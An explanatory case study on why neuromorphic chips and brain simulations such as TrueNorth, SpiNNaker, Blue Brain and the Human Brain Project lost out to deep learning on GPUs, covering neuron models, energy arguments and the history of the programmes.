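# Why brain-inspired computing lost to deep learning on GPUs: a case study in AI forecasting

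## What were the two approaches, and what counts as losing?

Brain-inspired computing means building machines or writing programs that borrow from how brains process information. Some of this work stays close to biology. Neuromorphic hardware copies features of the brain, usually with units that exchange brief pulses and memory placed beside them. Brain simulations are computer models of nerve cells and their connections, built to reproduce the activity of brain tissue. Deep learning borrows far less from biology. It trains artificial neural networks with many layers by adjusting their weights to reduce error on data. It runs mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), which were built for video games and do many identical arithmetic operations at once.

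Between about 2005 and 2023, governments and companies funded large neuromorphic and simulation programmes, while deep learning became the dominant approach to AI. Both lines of work had already appeared in the first issue of the journal *Neural Computation* in 1989, according to *Neuromorphic Engineering* (2022), a history by Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who started the neuromorphic field. Some papers in that issue trained networks in software on general-purpose computers, and others described low-power circuits for analysing sights and sounds in real time. The two seemed unrelated at the time. By 2022, Mead wrote, the software approach was central to industrial computing, while the circuits had only recently reached the market.

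### Neurons that spike

A neuron is a cell that collects electrical signals from other cells and sometimes sends one of its own. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a standard textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, divides it into three working parts: branching dendrites that gather input, a cell body (the soma) that combines it, and an axon that carries the output away. The junction between two neurons is a synapse, and a single neuron in the cortex often connects to more than 10,000 others. The output is a spike, a pulse of about 100 millivolts (mV) that lasts one or two milliseconds (ms). A neuron's spikes all look alike, so only their number and timing carry information.

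At rest, the inside of a neuron is at about −65 mV relative to the outside. A spike arriving at an excitatory synapse raises this voltage by roughly 1 mV, and one at an inhibitory synapse lowers it. The neuron fires when the voltage climbs 20 to 30 mV above rest, which takes about 20 to 50 incoming spikes within a short window. It then cannot fire again for a brief refractory period.

The simplest widely used model of this behaviour is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The same textbook's section on *Integrate-And-Fire Models* derives it by treating the cell membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, beside a resistor, through which charge leaks away:

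$$\tau_m \frac{du}{dt} = -(u - u_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $u$ is the voltage, $u_{\text{rest}}$ its resting value, $I(t)$ the input current and $R$ the membrane's resistance. The time constant $\tau_m$, typically about 10 ms, sets how quickly a disturbance fades. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest and the second pushes it away. Under a separate rule, the model records a spike and resets the voltage when $u$ reaches a threshold.

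In *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker...*, van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018) simulated a patch of cortex using neurons with a time constant of 10 ms, a resistance of 40 megaohms, a resting and reset voltage of −65 mV, a threshold of −50 mV and a refractory period of 2 ms. If a steady current of 1 nanoampere flows into one of these neurons, $RI$ is 40 mV, so the voltage rises from −65 mV toward −25 mV, well above the threshold. The gap between the voltage and −25 mV shrinks by about a tenth every millisecond. The voltage reaches −61.2 mV after 1 ms, then −57.7, −54.6 and −51.8 mV over the next three milliseconds, and crosses the threshold at 4.7 ms. The neuron then spikes, returns to −65 mV and stays there for 2 ms before the voltage rises again, which gives about 150 spikes a second.

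A current of 0.3 nanoamperes would never make this neuron fire, because the voltage would level off at −53 mV. If the larger current stopped after 3 ms, nearly two-thirds of the accumulated voltage would leak away within the next 10 ms. Inputs therefore add up only if they arrive close together. *Fully Spiking Neural Implementation of Lambda-Calculus Beta-Reduction via Biologically Documented Mechanisms* (2026) uses this property to perform a step of symbolic computation with such neurons. Their time constants range from 2 ms, for cells that detect near-simultaneous inputs, to 300 ms, for a cell that keeps a running count.

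### Artificial neurons and what training does

The artificial neuron of deep learning has no voltage, no refractory period and no spikes. It multiplies each input $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function $f$:

$$y = f\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i\Big)$$

A common choice of $f$ leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs of 0.5 and 2 and weights of 0.8 and −0.1, the total and the output are both 0.2. One can loosely read that output as a firing rate, but the unit stores no information about when its inputs arrived.

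Training sets the weights. The network receives an example, such as a photograph with the label "cat", and computes an output, which the training program compares with the right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation passes the error backwards through the same connections and works out how much each weight contributed to it. Each weight then shifts slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats over a very large number of examples. Mead describes this as sliding downhill on a surface of errors. The surface must have no steps, so a small change in a weight should produce a small change in the output. Spiking neurons fit this scheme badly because a spike either happens or does not. After training, the weights stay fixed and users run the network on new inputs, which is called inference and takes much less computation.

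### A scale of biological fidelity

Biological fidelity means how much of the brain's known detail a model or chip reproduces. The most detailed models include ion channels, the pores through which charged atoms cross the cell membrane, and each cell's full branching shape, so voltage varies within a cell. Blue Brain, a simulation project at EPFL in Lausanne, is an example. *Overview of the SpiNNaker system architecture*, by Furber, Lester and colleagues, describes it as combining laboratory neuroscience and supercomputing with the aim of producing high-fidelity models.

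Point neurons are in the middle. They spike but have no shape, so every input acts directly on the cell body. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is one example. SpiNNaker, the University of Manchester machine that Furber's group designed around a million small processors, is optimised for point neurons. Dharmendra Modha (2014) announced IBM's TrueNorth, a chip with a million spiking neurons, in *Archives for August 2014*. Its circuits implement leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. According to the tutorial *Brain inspired computing with SpiNNaker*, the Heidelberg machine BrainScaleS uses analogue circuits to implement a somewhat richer point neuron.

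Both approaches imitated the brain, but deep learning did so more loosely. It is at the abstract end of the scale, with continuous outputs in place of spikes, though its units go back to a 1943 model of the neuron by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts. In a 2018 interview with the trade magazine DCD, Mead said the field had learned one thing from the brain, that the average neuron has several thousand inputs, and that this had led to deep learning. But he called the idea that deep learning had captured what the brain does "the furthest thing from the truth".

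The scale covers only the individual neuron, and a project can model some features of the brain closely while simplifying others. The cortical model that van Albada and colleagues ran has very simple neurons, but it joins 77,169 of them through about 300 million synapses, with connection probabilities taken from anatomical and physiological surveys. SpiNNaker runs spiking models on ordinary ARM processors, of the kind found in mobile phones, and according to the tutorial, "neurocomputer" may be a better word for it than "neuromorphic". Researchers also didn't know which biological details mattered. In a manuscript of January 2012, Furber and colleagues wrote that it was unresolved how much of a neuron's complexity serves information processing and how much is a by-product of evolution and of the cell's need to grow and find energy. They designed their machine on the assumption that simple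 neuron models would be enough.

### Why the founders expected to save energy

Mead worked on chip design before he turned to the brain. In the late 1970s he and Lynn Conway changed how engineers design chips with very large numbers of transistors, and he concluded that conventional computers used perhaps a thousandth of what the silicon could do. From 1986 he and his students built chips modelled on touch, hearing and vision.

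Mead's *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990) argued for brain-inspired computing with a rough comparison of energy use. A microprocessor of the day performed about 10 million operations a second on 1 watt, or 10⁻⁷ joules per operation. The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives about ten pulses a second. If each pulse counts as an operation, the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second on a few watts, or roughly 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, which made it a billion times more efficient than the microprocessor. Mead expected digital chips to improve by a further factor of 100 before they reached physical limits, which would still leave the brain 10 million times more efficient.

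He also explained why a digital operation took a million times the energy of switching a single transistor. Most of the charge filled the wires and not the transistors, which accounted for a factor of about 100, and one operation switched some 10,000 transistors, which accounted for the other factor of about 10,000. He therefore wanted designers to keep data close to where the chip uses it and to use the circuit's physics to do arithmetic. Currents that meet in one wire add up without any adding circuit, and a transistor's current rises exponentially with voltage, much as a nerve membrane's does.

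This was a serious engineering argument, and DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was still making a version of it in 2008. In its call for proposals for SyNAPSE, the programme that paid for TrueNorth, DARPA said that programmable machines were inefficient in real-world environments by a factor of one million to one billion (reproduced in Modha, 2008, *SyNAPSE*). But the comparison treats one pulse at one synapse as equal to one digital operation, and nobody knew how many operations a pulse was really worth. It also doesn't show what a brain-like machine should compute. Mead acknowledged in 1990 that the nervous system comes without a manual. He later told MIT Technology Review, in remarks quoted by HPCwire (2013), that the silicon retinas and cochleas had worked but the whole was "a much bigger task than I had thought going in".

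Mead's limit for digital chips did not hold either. His 1990 estimate implied a floor of about 10⁻⁹ joules per operation. In his 2022 history, he estimated that a digital chip holding a network of 10¹² weights would use about 0.05 joules on each pass, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per weight. Part of that gain comes from less precise multiplications, which use only 4 bits. Even so, digital chips achieved much of the energy saving that was supposed to require brain-like circuits. Mead still thought analogue circuits could cut the power of inference by another factor of 10,000.

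### The programmes, 2005 to 2026

Most of the dates below come from DCD's interviews, Mead's history and the Human Brain Project's *Foresight Report on Future Neuroscience* (2015).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2005 | The neuroscientist Henry Markram starts Blue Brain at EPFL |
| 2008 | DARPA calls for SyNAPSE proposals in April and has awarded the first contracts by November |
| 2011 | IBM builds a digital core with 256 spiking neurons |
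| October 2012 | AlexNet, a deep network trained on two GPUs, wins an image-recognition contest with 15.3% error; the next best entry has 26.2% |
| October 2013 | The Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme costed at €1 billion, begins |
| August 2014 | IBM announces TrueNorth |
| 2015 | Google has its own deep-learning chip, the TPU, at work in its data centres |
| 2017 | Intel announces Loihi, a neuromorphic research chip |
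| 2018 | SpiNNaker reaches a million processor cores |
| 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights |
| 2023 | The Human Brain Project ends |
| 2026 | Deep networks underlie the leading AI systems; research on spiking networks continues |

### Three aims, three verdicts

Whether an approach lost depends on what it was for, and the brain-inspired programmes mixed three aims. The first was to build capable AI, meaning machines that see, understand speech or do other useful work. The second was to use little energy, which can only be compared between machines that do the same task equally well. As van Albada and colleagues point out, a machine can produce a very inaccurate answer as fast as one likes. The third was to understand the brain, which is tested by whether a model explains or predicts what healthy or diseased brain tissue does.

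SyNAPSE's stated goals were capability and efficiency. DARPA wanted "useful, intelligent machines", and Defense One's *DARPA seeks to mimic in silicon the mammalian brain* (2008) listed processing video images among the intended uses. Nanowerk's *Pioneering research to develop electronics that function like biological brains* (2008) reported that HRL Laboratories, one of the contractors, promised electronics that would simulate the brain's "cognitive capabilities and efficiencies". But the target that IBM announced it had met in 2014 was a processor with a million neurons, a measure of size that a chip could meet without being good at any task.

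SpiNNaker's designers mainly wanted to understand the brain by simulating it at biological speed, and hoped this would also teach them about efficient, fault-tolerant computing. Furber's motive was closer to AI. He told DCD that after 20 years of faster processors, computers still could not manage vision and speech as well as a baby, and he hoped that knowledge of the brain would help him "build better machines".

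Blue Brain was mainly a neuroscience project, so its defenders can fairly object that it was never competing to build AI. That objection is weaker for the Human Brain Project, which grew out of it. Markram (2012), who led the Human Brain Project when it began, argued in Scientific American that a simulated brain would help researchers study autism and test drugs, and would reveal ways to build more powerful computers. The project stated all three aims. Its entry in CORDIS, the European Union's research database, described future devices "far more powerful, more intelligent and more energy efficient than today". A University of Milan page on a later phase mentioned the prospect of "a major advancement over current deep learning approaches". The project's official goal from 2012 was more cautious. It was to "lay the technical foundation" for a new kind of brain research, and to act as a catalyst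 for new treatments and brain-like computing. When the project declared after ten years that it "has delivered", it was judging itself against this more cautious goal.

Deep learning's builders made no comparable promises about energy or neuroscience. The AlexNet paper predicted better results simply from faster GPUs and bigger datasets. Nvidia's H100, a later chip for such work, draws 700 watts. Brain-inspired computing therefore lost on capable AI, a goal that both sides shared and deep networks reached. On energy, the answer depends on the task and the accuracy required. Deep learning wasn't competing to understand the brain, so on that goal each programme can only be judged against its own promises.

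Any such verdict could also change over time, as it did for neural networks, which were once a failed bubble themselves. Mead told DCD that they became popular in the 1980s, solved only toy problems, and then went through a long period without funding or interest. He said a small group worked on them for 30 years before the rest of the world joined in, and he expected neuromorphic chips to catch on eventually too.

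## What did SyNAPSE and TrueNorth set out to do, and what did they achieve?

DARPA paid for TrueNorth through its SyNAPSE programme, short for Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics. "Adaptive" and "plastic" refer to learning, since a plastic synapse changes its strength with experience. DARPA funded two main teams of companies and universities, one led by IBM and the other by HRL Laboratories, a research company owned jointly by Boeing and General Motors. HRL's contract dates from 7 October 2008, according to SAM Daily's award notice, *Systems of Neuromorphic Adaptive Plastic Scalable Electronics (SyNAPSE)* (2008).

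### DARPA's targets, phase by phase

DARPA's 2008 call for proposals sought electronics "scalable to biological levels", according to the summary Modha quoted. The summary divided the work into hardware, architecture, simulation and an environment for the machines to operate in, but gave no number of neurons. DARPA included numbers in its later budget requests, with a detailed set in *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012).

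*A Compiler for Scalable Placement and Routing of Brain-like Architectures* (Srinivasa, 2013) gives the dates of HRL's first three phases, which DARPA numbered from zero. The plan for phase 4 comes from *DARPA shells out $21m for IBM cat brain chip* (Morgan, 2011), in the technology site The Register. DARPA listed its targets by financial year, so the phases they are matched to in this table are approximate.

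| Phase | Dates | Work or target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | October 2008 to September 2009 | Make electronic synapses and simulate small circuits that use them |
| 1 | September 2009 to March 2011 | Build prototype chips; specify a process that fits 1 million neurons and 10 billion synapses on a square centimetre |
| 2 | March 2011 to January 2013 | Design a system with 1 million neurons and 10 billion synapses; simulate it doing tasks like those given to mice |
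| 3 | Planned from 2013 | Make million-neuron chips and test their behaviour in a virtual world; design a system of about 100 million neurons from many chips |
| 4 | Planned | Put the 100-million-neuron system in a robot; simulate and design a system of about 10 billion neurons |

The work ran late from the start. The first phase took 11 months instead of the nine planned in HRL's 2008 announcement, which Nanowerk carried, and the second took almost 19 months instead of 15.

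Accounts of SyNAPSE's final goal differ by a factor of 100. In 2008 HRL spoke of about 100 million neurons and a trillion synapses, and the hardware that DARPA planned for the later phases had about that many neurons. Scientific American reported that SyNAPSE was building a processor with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would take up no more than two litres and use one kilowatt of power. In Morgan's account of phase 4, the system of 10 billion neurons appears only as a simulation and a "human level design". IBM's press release, carried by the trade site RoboticsTomorrow as *IBM Unveils Cognitive Computing Chips* (2011), described the two-litre machine as IBM's long-term goal. Reporters treated it as the programme's target, although it went beyond the programme's planned hardware. Both goals are based on 10,000 synapses per neuron, about the number in the cortex.

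DARPA also wanted robots that could replace people in dangerous places on land, under water and in the air. In its 2012 document, the agency called for a simulated world to test perception, planning and navigation, and for trials on small drones. These targets were much vaguer than the neuron counts. For example, "comparable to those routinely tested in mice" describes a kind of task but doesn't set a score that a machine has to reach.

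### The cat-scale simulation

IBM began with a software simulation, which Modha announced in November 2009. It had 1 billion spiking neurons and 10 trillion synapses, more than in a cat's cerebral cortex. It ran on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. The memory came to about 15 bytes per synapse, enough to store a connection's target, its strength and little else.

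The simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. Modha described it as equivalent to 1,000 future chips, each with a million neurons and 10 billion synapses, which was the chip size DARPA was asking for.

"Cat-scale" referred to these counts, not to a cat's abilities. The model had no body and performed no behaviour. The program used point neurons and drew their connections at random, with probabilities based on measurements of cortical anatomy, rather than copying the wiring of a real cat. Henry Markram of Blue Brain publicly attacked the comparison with a cat. IBM had shown that a supercomputer could hold and update a spiking network of this size, which was useful for designing a chip. The simulation gave no evidence that such a network would become intelligent as it grew.

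It also showed that conventional computers were badly suited to the job. Modha later described another simulation that ran 1,500 times slower than real time, and estimated that a computer fast enough to run it in real time would need 12 gigawatts, whereas the brain uses 20 watts. He blamed both the materials and the architecture of computers, and IBM chose to change the architecture and keep ordinary silicon.

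### HRL's attempt with new materials

HRL took the riskier route of changing the materials too. Its engineers worked on memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, so a single tiny device can store a synapse's strength. In phase 1 they built what HRL Laboratories' *HRL to Develop Neuromorphic Chip for Intelligent Machines in DARPA’s SyNAPSE Programs* called the first working analogue memristor array compatible with standard chip manufacturing. According to Srinivasa's slides, the array measured 40 by 40, and each device could hold about ten levels.

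Wiring was a harder problem than storage. No flat chip has room for 10,000 separate wires to each of a million neurons, so HRL planned to share the wires over time. Neurons in the brain fire fewer than ten times a second. Electronic switches are vastly faster, so a chip can connect a neuron to a few others at a time and work through all its connections before the next spike is due. HRL's planned chip would have a million neurons and a million physical synapses, each standing in for 10,000 virtual ones, and would use 1 watt per square centimetre.

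In March 2013, two months after the scheduled end of phase 2, Srinivasa was still moving models onto the chip to check that they worked. The open problems he listed included that links between chips made errors and used too much power. He also wrote that useful applications depended on behaviour that emerges from learning, without programming, and that HRL was only "slowly making inroads" there. MIT Technology Review reported in 2014 that HRL had flown a chip on a small drone, where it learned to recognise rooms. This demonstrated learning on a chip, though one with only 576 neurons.

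### How TrueNorth works

TrueNorth grew out of two small prototypes that IBM announced in 2011, each with 256 neurons. One had 262,144 synapses that a programmer could set, and the other had 65,536 that learned. Modha lists the learning rule as spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse grows stronger if its input arrives just before the neuron fires and weaker if it arrives just after. In 2012 IBM used the programmable design to play the video game Pong, recognise handwritten digits, drive a robot in a virtual environment and recall stored patterns.

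The 2014 chip repeats one such core 4,096 times. Each core has 256 input lines, 256 neurons and a grid of memory cells, one for each point where an input line crosses a neuron. A cell holds a 1 if the two are connected and a 0 if they are not. In total, the chip has about a million neurons and 256 million synapses, the figures given in the abstract of the Science paper on the chip, as reproduced on History of Information.

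The chip works in steps of one millisecond. Suppose a spike arrives on input line 17 of a core. The core reads row 17 of its grid, finds, say, 100 cells that hold a 1, and adds a weight to the voltage of each of the 100 corresponding neurons. The delivery of one spike across one connection is called a synaptic event, so this spike produces 100 of them. Each neuron then leaks and checks its threshold, like any leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. If it fires, its spike travels through a network of routers to one input line on the same core or another.

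This design saves energy in two ways. The memory is next to the neurons that use it, so data travels short distances, as Mead had recommended. The chip is also event-driven: a core reads its synapses only when a spike arrives, and most neurons are silent most of the time. According to eWeek, IBM said the chip used 70 milliwatts when running at biological speed and could process 46 billion synaptic events per second per watt. That works out at 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per event. DARPA claimed in *SyNAPSE Program Develops Advanced Brain-Inspired Chip* (2014) that the chip used 100 times less power for complex processing than the best conventional chips. It was still about 200,000 times less efficient than the brain, by Mead's 1990 estimate.

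The savings came with restrictions. A neuron can receive at most 256 inputs and can send spikes to only one core, so reaching neurons on other cores takes extra copies of it. Its connections also have to share four possible weights, whereas an ordinary deep network can give each connection its own.

TrueNorth also cannot learn, so the programme's best-known chip was neither adaptive nor plastic. Engineers work out its connections on another computer and load them onto the chip. In its 2014 press release, IBM said it "envisions building" systems that adapt to the real world, starting from its 2011 prototype that could learn. One likely reason IBM left learning out of TrueNorth is that it takes up space on the chip, since that prototype had a quarter as many synapses as the 2011 prototype that could not learn.

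### How far it was from the goal

IBM met DARPA's target of a million neurons on a chip but missed the synapse target by a factor of 39, because each neuron had 256 synapses instead of 10,000. TrueNorth covers about 4.3 square centimetres, so it fell even further short on density, with roughly 60 million synapses per square centimetre instead of the 10 billion DARPA had asked for.

Set against IBM's long-term goal, the figures are:

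| | TrueNorth | Long-term goal | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1 million | 10 billion | 10,000 times (4 orders of magnitude) |
| Synapses | 256 million | 100 trillion | 390,000 times (5.6 orders of magnitude) |
| Synapses per neuron | 256 | 10,000 | 39 times |
| Power per synapse | 0.27 nanowatts | 0.01 nanowatts | 27 times |

Whether a scaled-up TrueNorth system would meet the power budget therefore depends on whether one counts neurons or synapses. Ten thousand chips would have 10 billion neurons and use 700 watts, within the one-kilowatt budget. Reaching 100 trillion synapses would take 390,000 chips and about 27 kilowatts, not counting the power needed to send spikes between chips. IBM's announcements gave both counts, but "a million neurons" was the milestone that matched the plan.

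Neuron count was also a poor guide to ability. The tasks IBM showed in 2012 ran on designs with 256 neurons per core, and the main demonstration in the 2014 paper was a network that found and labelled people and vehicles in video. This was useful, and the chip used only 63 milliwatts. But the network did recognition with fixed connections, while the plan had called for machines that would explore a virtual world, make decisions and learn from the results. IBM did not report TrueNorth passing tests of the kind used on mice. In fairness to DARPA, a programme manager needs milestones that a contractor can verifiably meet, and nobody had a good test of general animal intelligence in a chip.

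### Running deep networks on TrueNorth

By 2014 deep learning was the best available method for recognising images, and IBM's group set out to run it on TrueNorth. This was difficult because the chip's all-or-nothing spikes do not suit backpropagation, and its weights are too coarse to record the many tiny adjustments that training makes.

Esser, Merolla and colleagues (2016), in *Convolutional Networks for Fast, Energy-Efficient Neuromorphic Computing*, found a way around both. Convolutional networks are deep networks that apply the same small filters across a whole image. During training, the team kept a precise copy of every weight. To compute an output, the program rounded each weight to −1, 0 or 1, and each unit produced a 1 if its total reached the threshold and a 0 otherwise, as it would on the chip. To compute the corrections by backpropagation, the program replaced the abrupt threshold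 with a surrogate gradient, a smooth substitute that reflects how close a unit was to changing its output. It applied the corrections to the precise copy and rounded again. For example, several small increases could raise a precise weight from 0.45 to above 0.5, which would change the rounded weight from 0 to 1. The team trained the networks on GPUs and loaded only the rounded weights onto TrueNorth.

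They tested the chip on eight datasets, including photographs of objects, house numbers, traffic signs and company logos, as well as recorded speech sounds. The chip classified between 1,200 and 2,600 inputs a second on 25 to 275 milliwatts, or more than 6,000 inputs a second per watt. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a network on one chip classified 83.4% of images correctly, processing about 1,250 a second on 204 milliwatts. A larger network that needed several chips reached 89.3%.

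The best networks trained and run on GPUs were more accurate. In the same year, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Wide Residual Networks*, reached about 96% on CIFAR-10. The single TrueNorth chip made about four times as many mistakes, and the larger TrueNorth network made between two and three times as many. Accepting lower accuracy to save power might make sense for a battery-powered camera. But CIFAR-10 photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so the figure of 6,000 images per second per watt is weak evidence of how the chip would compare with a GPU on full-sized pictures.

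The work made TrueNorth viable as a product but weakened the original case for it. In its 2008 call, DARPA had said that the real world demands an intelligence that had "not yet been captured in an algorithmic-computational paradigm". Eight years later, the chip gave its best results by running networks that an algorithm, backpropagation, had trained on conventional hardware. Spiking made these networks more efficient to run but was not the source of their ability.

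### The turn to deep learning and NorthPole

By 2017 TrueNorth was used mainly to run deep networks. *A Low Power, Fully Event-Based Gesture Recognition System* (Amir, Taba and colleagues, 2017) describes a TrueNorth chip connected to a camera that records only changes in brightness. The chip ran a convolutional network that recognised hand gestures with 96.5% accuracy on less than 200 milliwatts. In the same year IBM announced a machine with 64 TrueNorth chips for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, also intended for deep networks. The machine had 64 million neurons, about two-thirds of the 100 million DARPA had planned, and 16 billion synapses, about a sixtieth of the planned trillion.

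Intel's Loihi chip, also announced in 2017, kept spiking neurons and put learning rules back on the chip, while IBM moved further from biology. *Neural Inference at the Frontier of Energy, Space, and Time* (Modha, Akopyan and colleagues, 2023) describes NorthPole, an IBM chip with no spiking neurons. It does the ordinary multiplications and additions of a deep network, using whole numbers of 8, 4 or 2 bits. Like TrueNorth, it only runs networks trained elsewhere.

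NorthPole keeps the brain-inspired idea of storing data close to where it is processed. Each of its 256 cores has its own memory beside its arithmetic circuits, and the chip has no external memory to fetch weights from. On ResNet-50, a widely used network for labelling photographs, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a comparable manufacturing process. This supports Mead's argument that moving data wastes most of the energy in a computer, and it suggests that a chip can avoid much of that waste without copying the neuron. However, a network has to fit in the memory on the chip, so larger networks must be spread over many chips. A recent post on Modha's website is about a NorthPole system for running large language models.

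## Why did the Human Brain Project not simulate a human brain?

While IBM simplified the neuron to fit it on a chip, Henry Markram's group at EPFL in Lausanne tried to leave out as little as possible. In 2005 IBM and EPFL had agreed to show off Blue Gene/L, then the world's fastest supercomputer, by simulating brain tissue on it, and Markram named the project Blue Brain. By 2009 Markram and IBM had fallen out. Markram called Modha's cat-scale simulation "a scam" in a letter to IBM's chief technology officer, which he copied to reporters.

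The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung tells this story in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American. He agreed that Markram's model neurons were more realistic. But he thought the attack also cast doubt on Blue Brain, because nobody could tell whether its simulation was right either.

### How Blue Brain rebuilt a piece of cortex

Blue Brain worked from the bottom up. Its researchers expected realistic activity to emerge, without anyone programming it in, if they modelled the parts accurately and connected them by the right rules. *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) applied this method to a piece of two-week-old rats' cortex that handles touch from the hind limb.

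The researchers began by recording from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain and staining them. About 2,000 took the stain well enough for experts to classify them by shape, and the team made 3D digital tracings of 1,009 of these. They distinguished 55 shapes. They also injected current into more than 3,900 neurons and sorted the responses into 11 firing patterns, such as regular, stuttering or irregular. Combining shapes with firing patterns gave 207 types of neuron.

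Next the team worked out how many neurons to place and where. Published counts of neurons per cubic millimetre differed by a factor of two, and all were too low to account for the number of synapses in the tissue. The team made its own count, about 109,000 per cubic millimetre, and put about 31,000 model neurons in a six-sided column 2 millimetres tall with a volume of 0.29 cubic millimetres.

Nobody had a wiring diagram of this tissue, so the team inferred one. A program found the roughly 638 million points where one neuron's axon passed close enough to another's dendrite to form a synapse. Real tissue has far fewer synapses, so the program deleted all but about 37 million of these points, using rules based on measurements. For example, connected neurons in the cortex usually share several synapses, so it removed connections that had too few.

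The team also had to set the strengths of the synapses. The model had 1,941 types of connection between neurons of different shapes, and experimenters had never measured the strength of most of them. The team filled the gaps with averages for broad classes, such as all connections from excitatory to inhibitory neurons. They then checked ten types of connection they had not used to set the strengths. The simulated and measured responses had a correlation of 0.6, so the averages were informative but far from exact.

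Finally, a supercomputer ran the model. The program divided each neuron into hundreds of small compartments and calculated how the voltage in each one changed.

### What the reconstruction got right

The best test concerned calcium, which affects how readily synapses release their chemical signals. Experimenters usually keep brain slices in a fluid with about twice as much calcium as a living brain has. At that level, the simulated neurons fired together in slow bursts, about one a second. When calcium was lowered to the level in a living brain, the bursts disappeared and the neurons fired irregularly. Markram and colleagues then recorded from real slices at both levels and saw the change the simulation had predicted. The result suggested that some experiments on slices give misleading results about the living brain.

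The team also compared the model with published recordings from living animals. In one comparison, they activated 60 incoming nerve fibres to imitate the flick of a whisker. Most simulated neurons responded within 10 to 20 milliseconds, and inhibitory neurons generally responded first, as in real rats. Fewer simulated neurons reduced their firing than in the animals. The team did not adjust the model to fit these results. However, they ran all the comparisons near the calcium level at which the bursts disappear, and the patterns they were looking for appeared only there.

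Markram and colleagues were open about what their model left out. Its synapses did not undergo long-term changes, so it could not learn. It also lacked glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits behave), and connections from other areas of the cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 2.8 million times as many as the model.

### What the Human Brain Project promised for computing

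When that paper appeared, Markram's larger project, the Human Brain Project, had been running for two years. He had said in 2009 that a simulated human brain was ten years away, and the project was supposed to supply the people and computers. According to its official description in CORDIS, the project would go beyond better computing devices and "ultimately" emulate the brain's computational capabilities.

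The Human Brain Project's founders planned six technical platforms, two of which were meant to turn brain models into machines. In a one-page summary, the project said the neuromorphic platform would translate brain models into a new class of hardware. The neurorobotics platform would let scientists and companies experiment with virtual robots controlled by such models. The proposal aimed at more efficient machines that could "evolve and learn like the brain", according to *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), the independent review that the European Commission published after the project ended.

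The same reviewers noted that the original proposal, which dates from 2012, did not mention artificial intelligence. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest that year. The founders expected brain-like computing to come out of brain research and did not plan for deep learning, a rival method that was already improving quickly. The project added work on AI later.

The project emphasized computing partly because its funding scheme supported information technology. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist at the French research agency CNRS, was a member of the project. He wrote in *How Blue is the Sky?* (2021) that Markram and the physicist Karlheinz Meier, a founder of European neuromorphic research, strengthened the computing side of the proposal in the last stage of the competition. In his view, the project lost the trust of neuroscientists as a result, because they felt it had dropped an essential part of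 its original scientific aim.

### The dispute of 2014

In 2014, within a year of the project's launch, Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut much of its cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains perceive, remember and decide. A network of 18 laboratories left as a result, according to Scientific American's 2023 retrospective, *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*.

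The *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*, published by neuroscientists on 7 July 2014, supported large-scale spending on brain research but objected to how the project was spending its money. Three days later the news service Science|Business reported in *Brainstorm* (2014) that more than 500 scientists had signed. The signatories accused the project of opaque decisions and unsuitable objectives, and threatened to boycott it. Zach Mainen, who spoke for them in Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Threaten to Boycott the Human Brain Project*, described the project as a narrow computing effort without "a realistic plan for understanding brain function".

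The project's leaders replied that they were "saddened" and invited the critics to talk, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. They said the project's fundamental aim was to serve researchers in neuroscience, medicine and computing. Markram later told Scientific American that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

In September 2014 the project's board set up a mediation committee of 27 people from inside and outside the project, which published its report in March 2015. The mediators wanted fewer activities and concrete objectives that the project could reach in the time it had. They recommended several complementary models at different scales, and wanted cognitive neuroscience back in the core programme. They also wanted the project to open part of its budget to outside groups and to describe its aims "clearly and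 faithfully".

In February 2015 the project's board voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger body. Katrin Amunts, who maps the human brain at the Jülich research centre in Germany, became scientific director in 2016. Under the new plan, the main product was a shared set of data, software and computers for brain researchers. Simulation was still important, but the project was no longer organised around building one model of a whole human brain.

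### The technical obstacles

The technical problems were severe enough to prevent the Human Brain Project from simulating a human brain under any management.

The first reason was missing data on connections. Seung pointed out that nobody had a connectome, a complete map of connections, for any cortex, and that Blue Brain assumed synapses form by chance wherever axons and dendrites meet. Researchers had already found exceptions to this assumption. The pruning rules in the 2015 paper were a serious answer to the criticism, and they reproduced one of the findings that the simpler assumption got wrong. But they produced only a statistically plausible circuit, which would not contain an animal's memories and skills if those depend on which particular neurons connect.

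A connectome alone wouldn't have been enough, because simulating a brain also requires knowing how each neuron and synapse behaves. Biologists already had the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, but when Seung wrote, researchers had simulated only small parts of its nervous system. They lacked good models of its neurons, and the connectome didn't show which synapses were excitatory and which were inhibitory.

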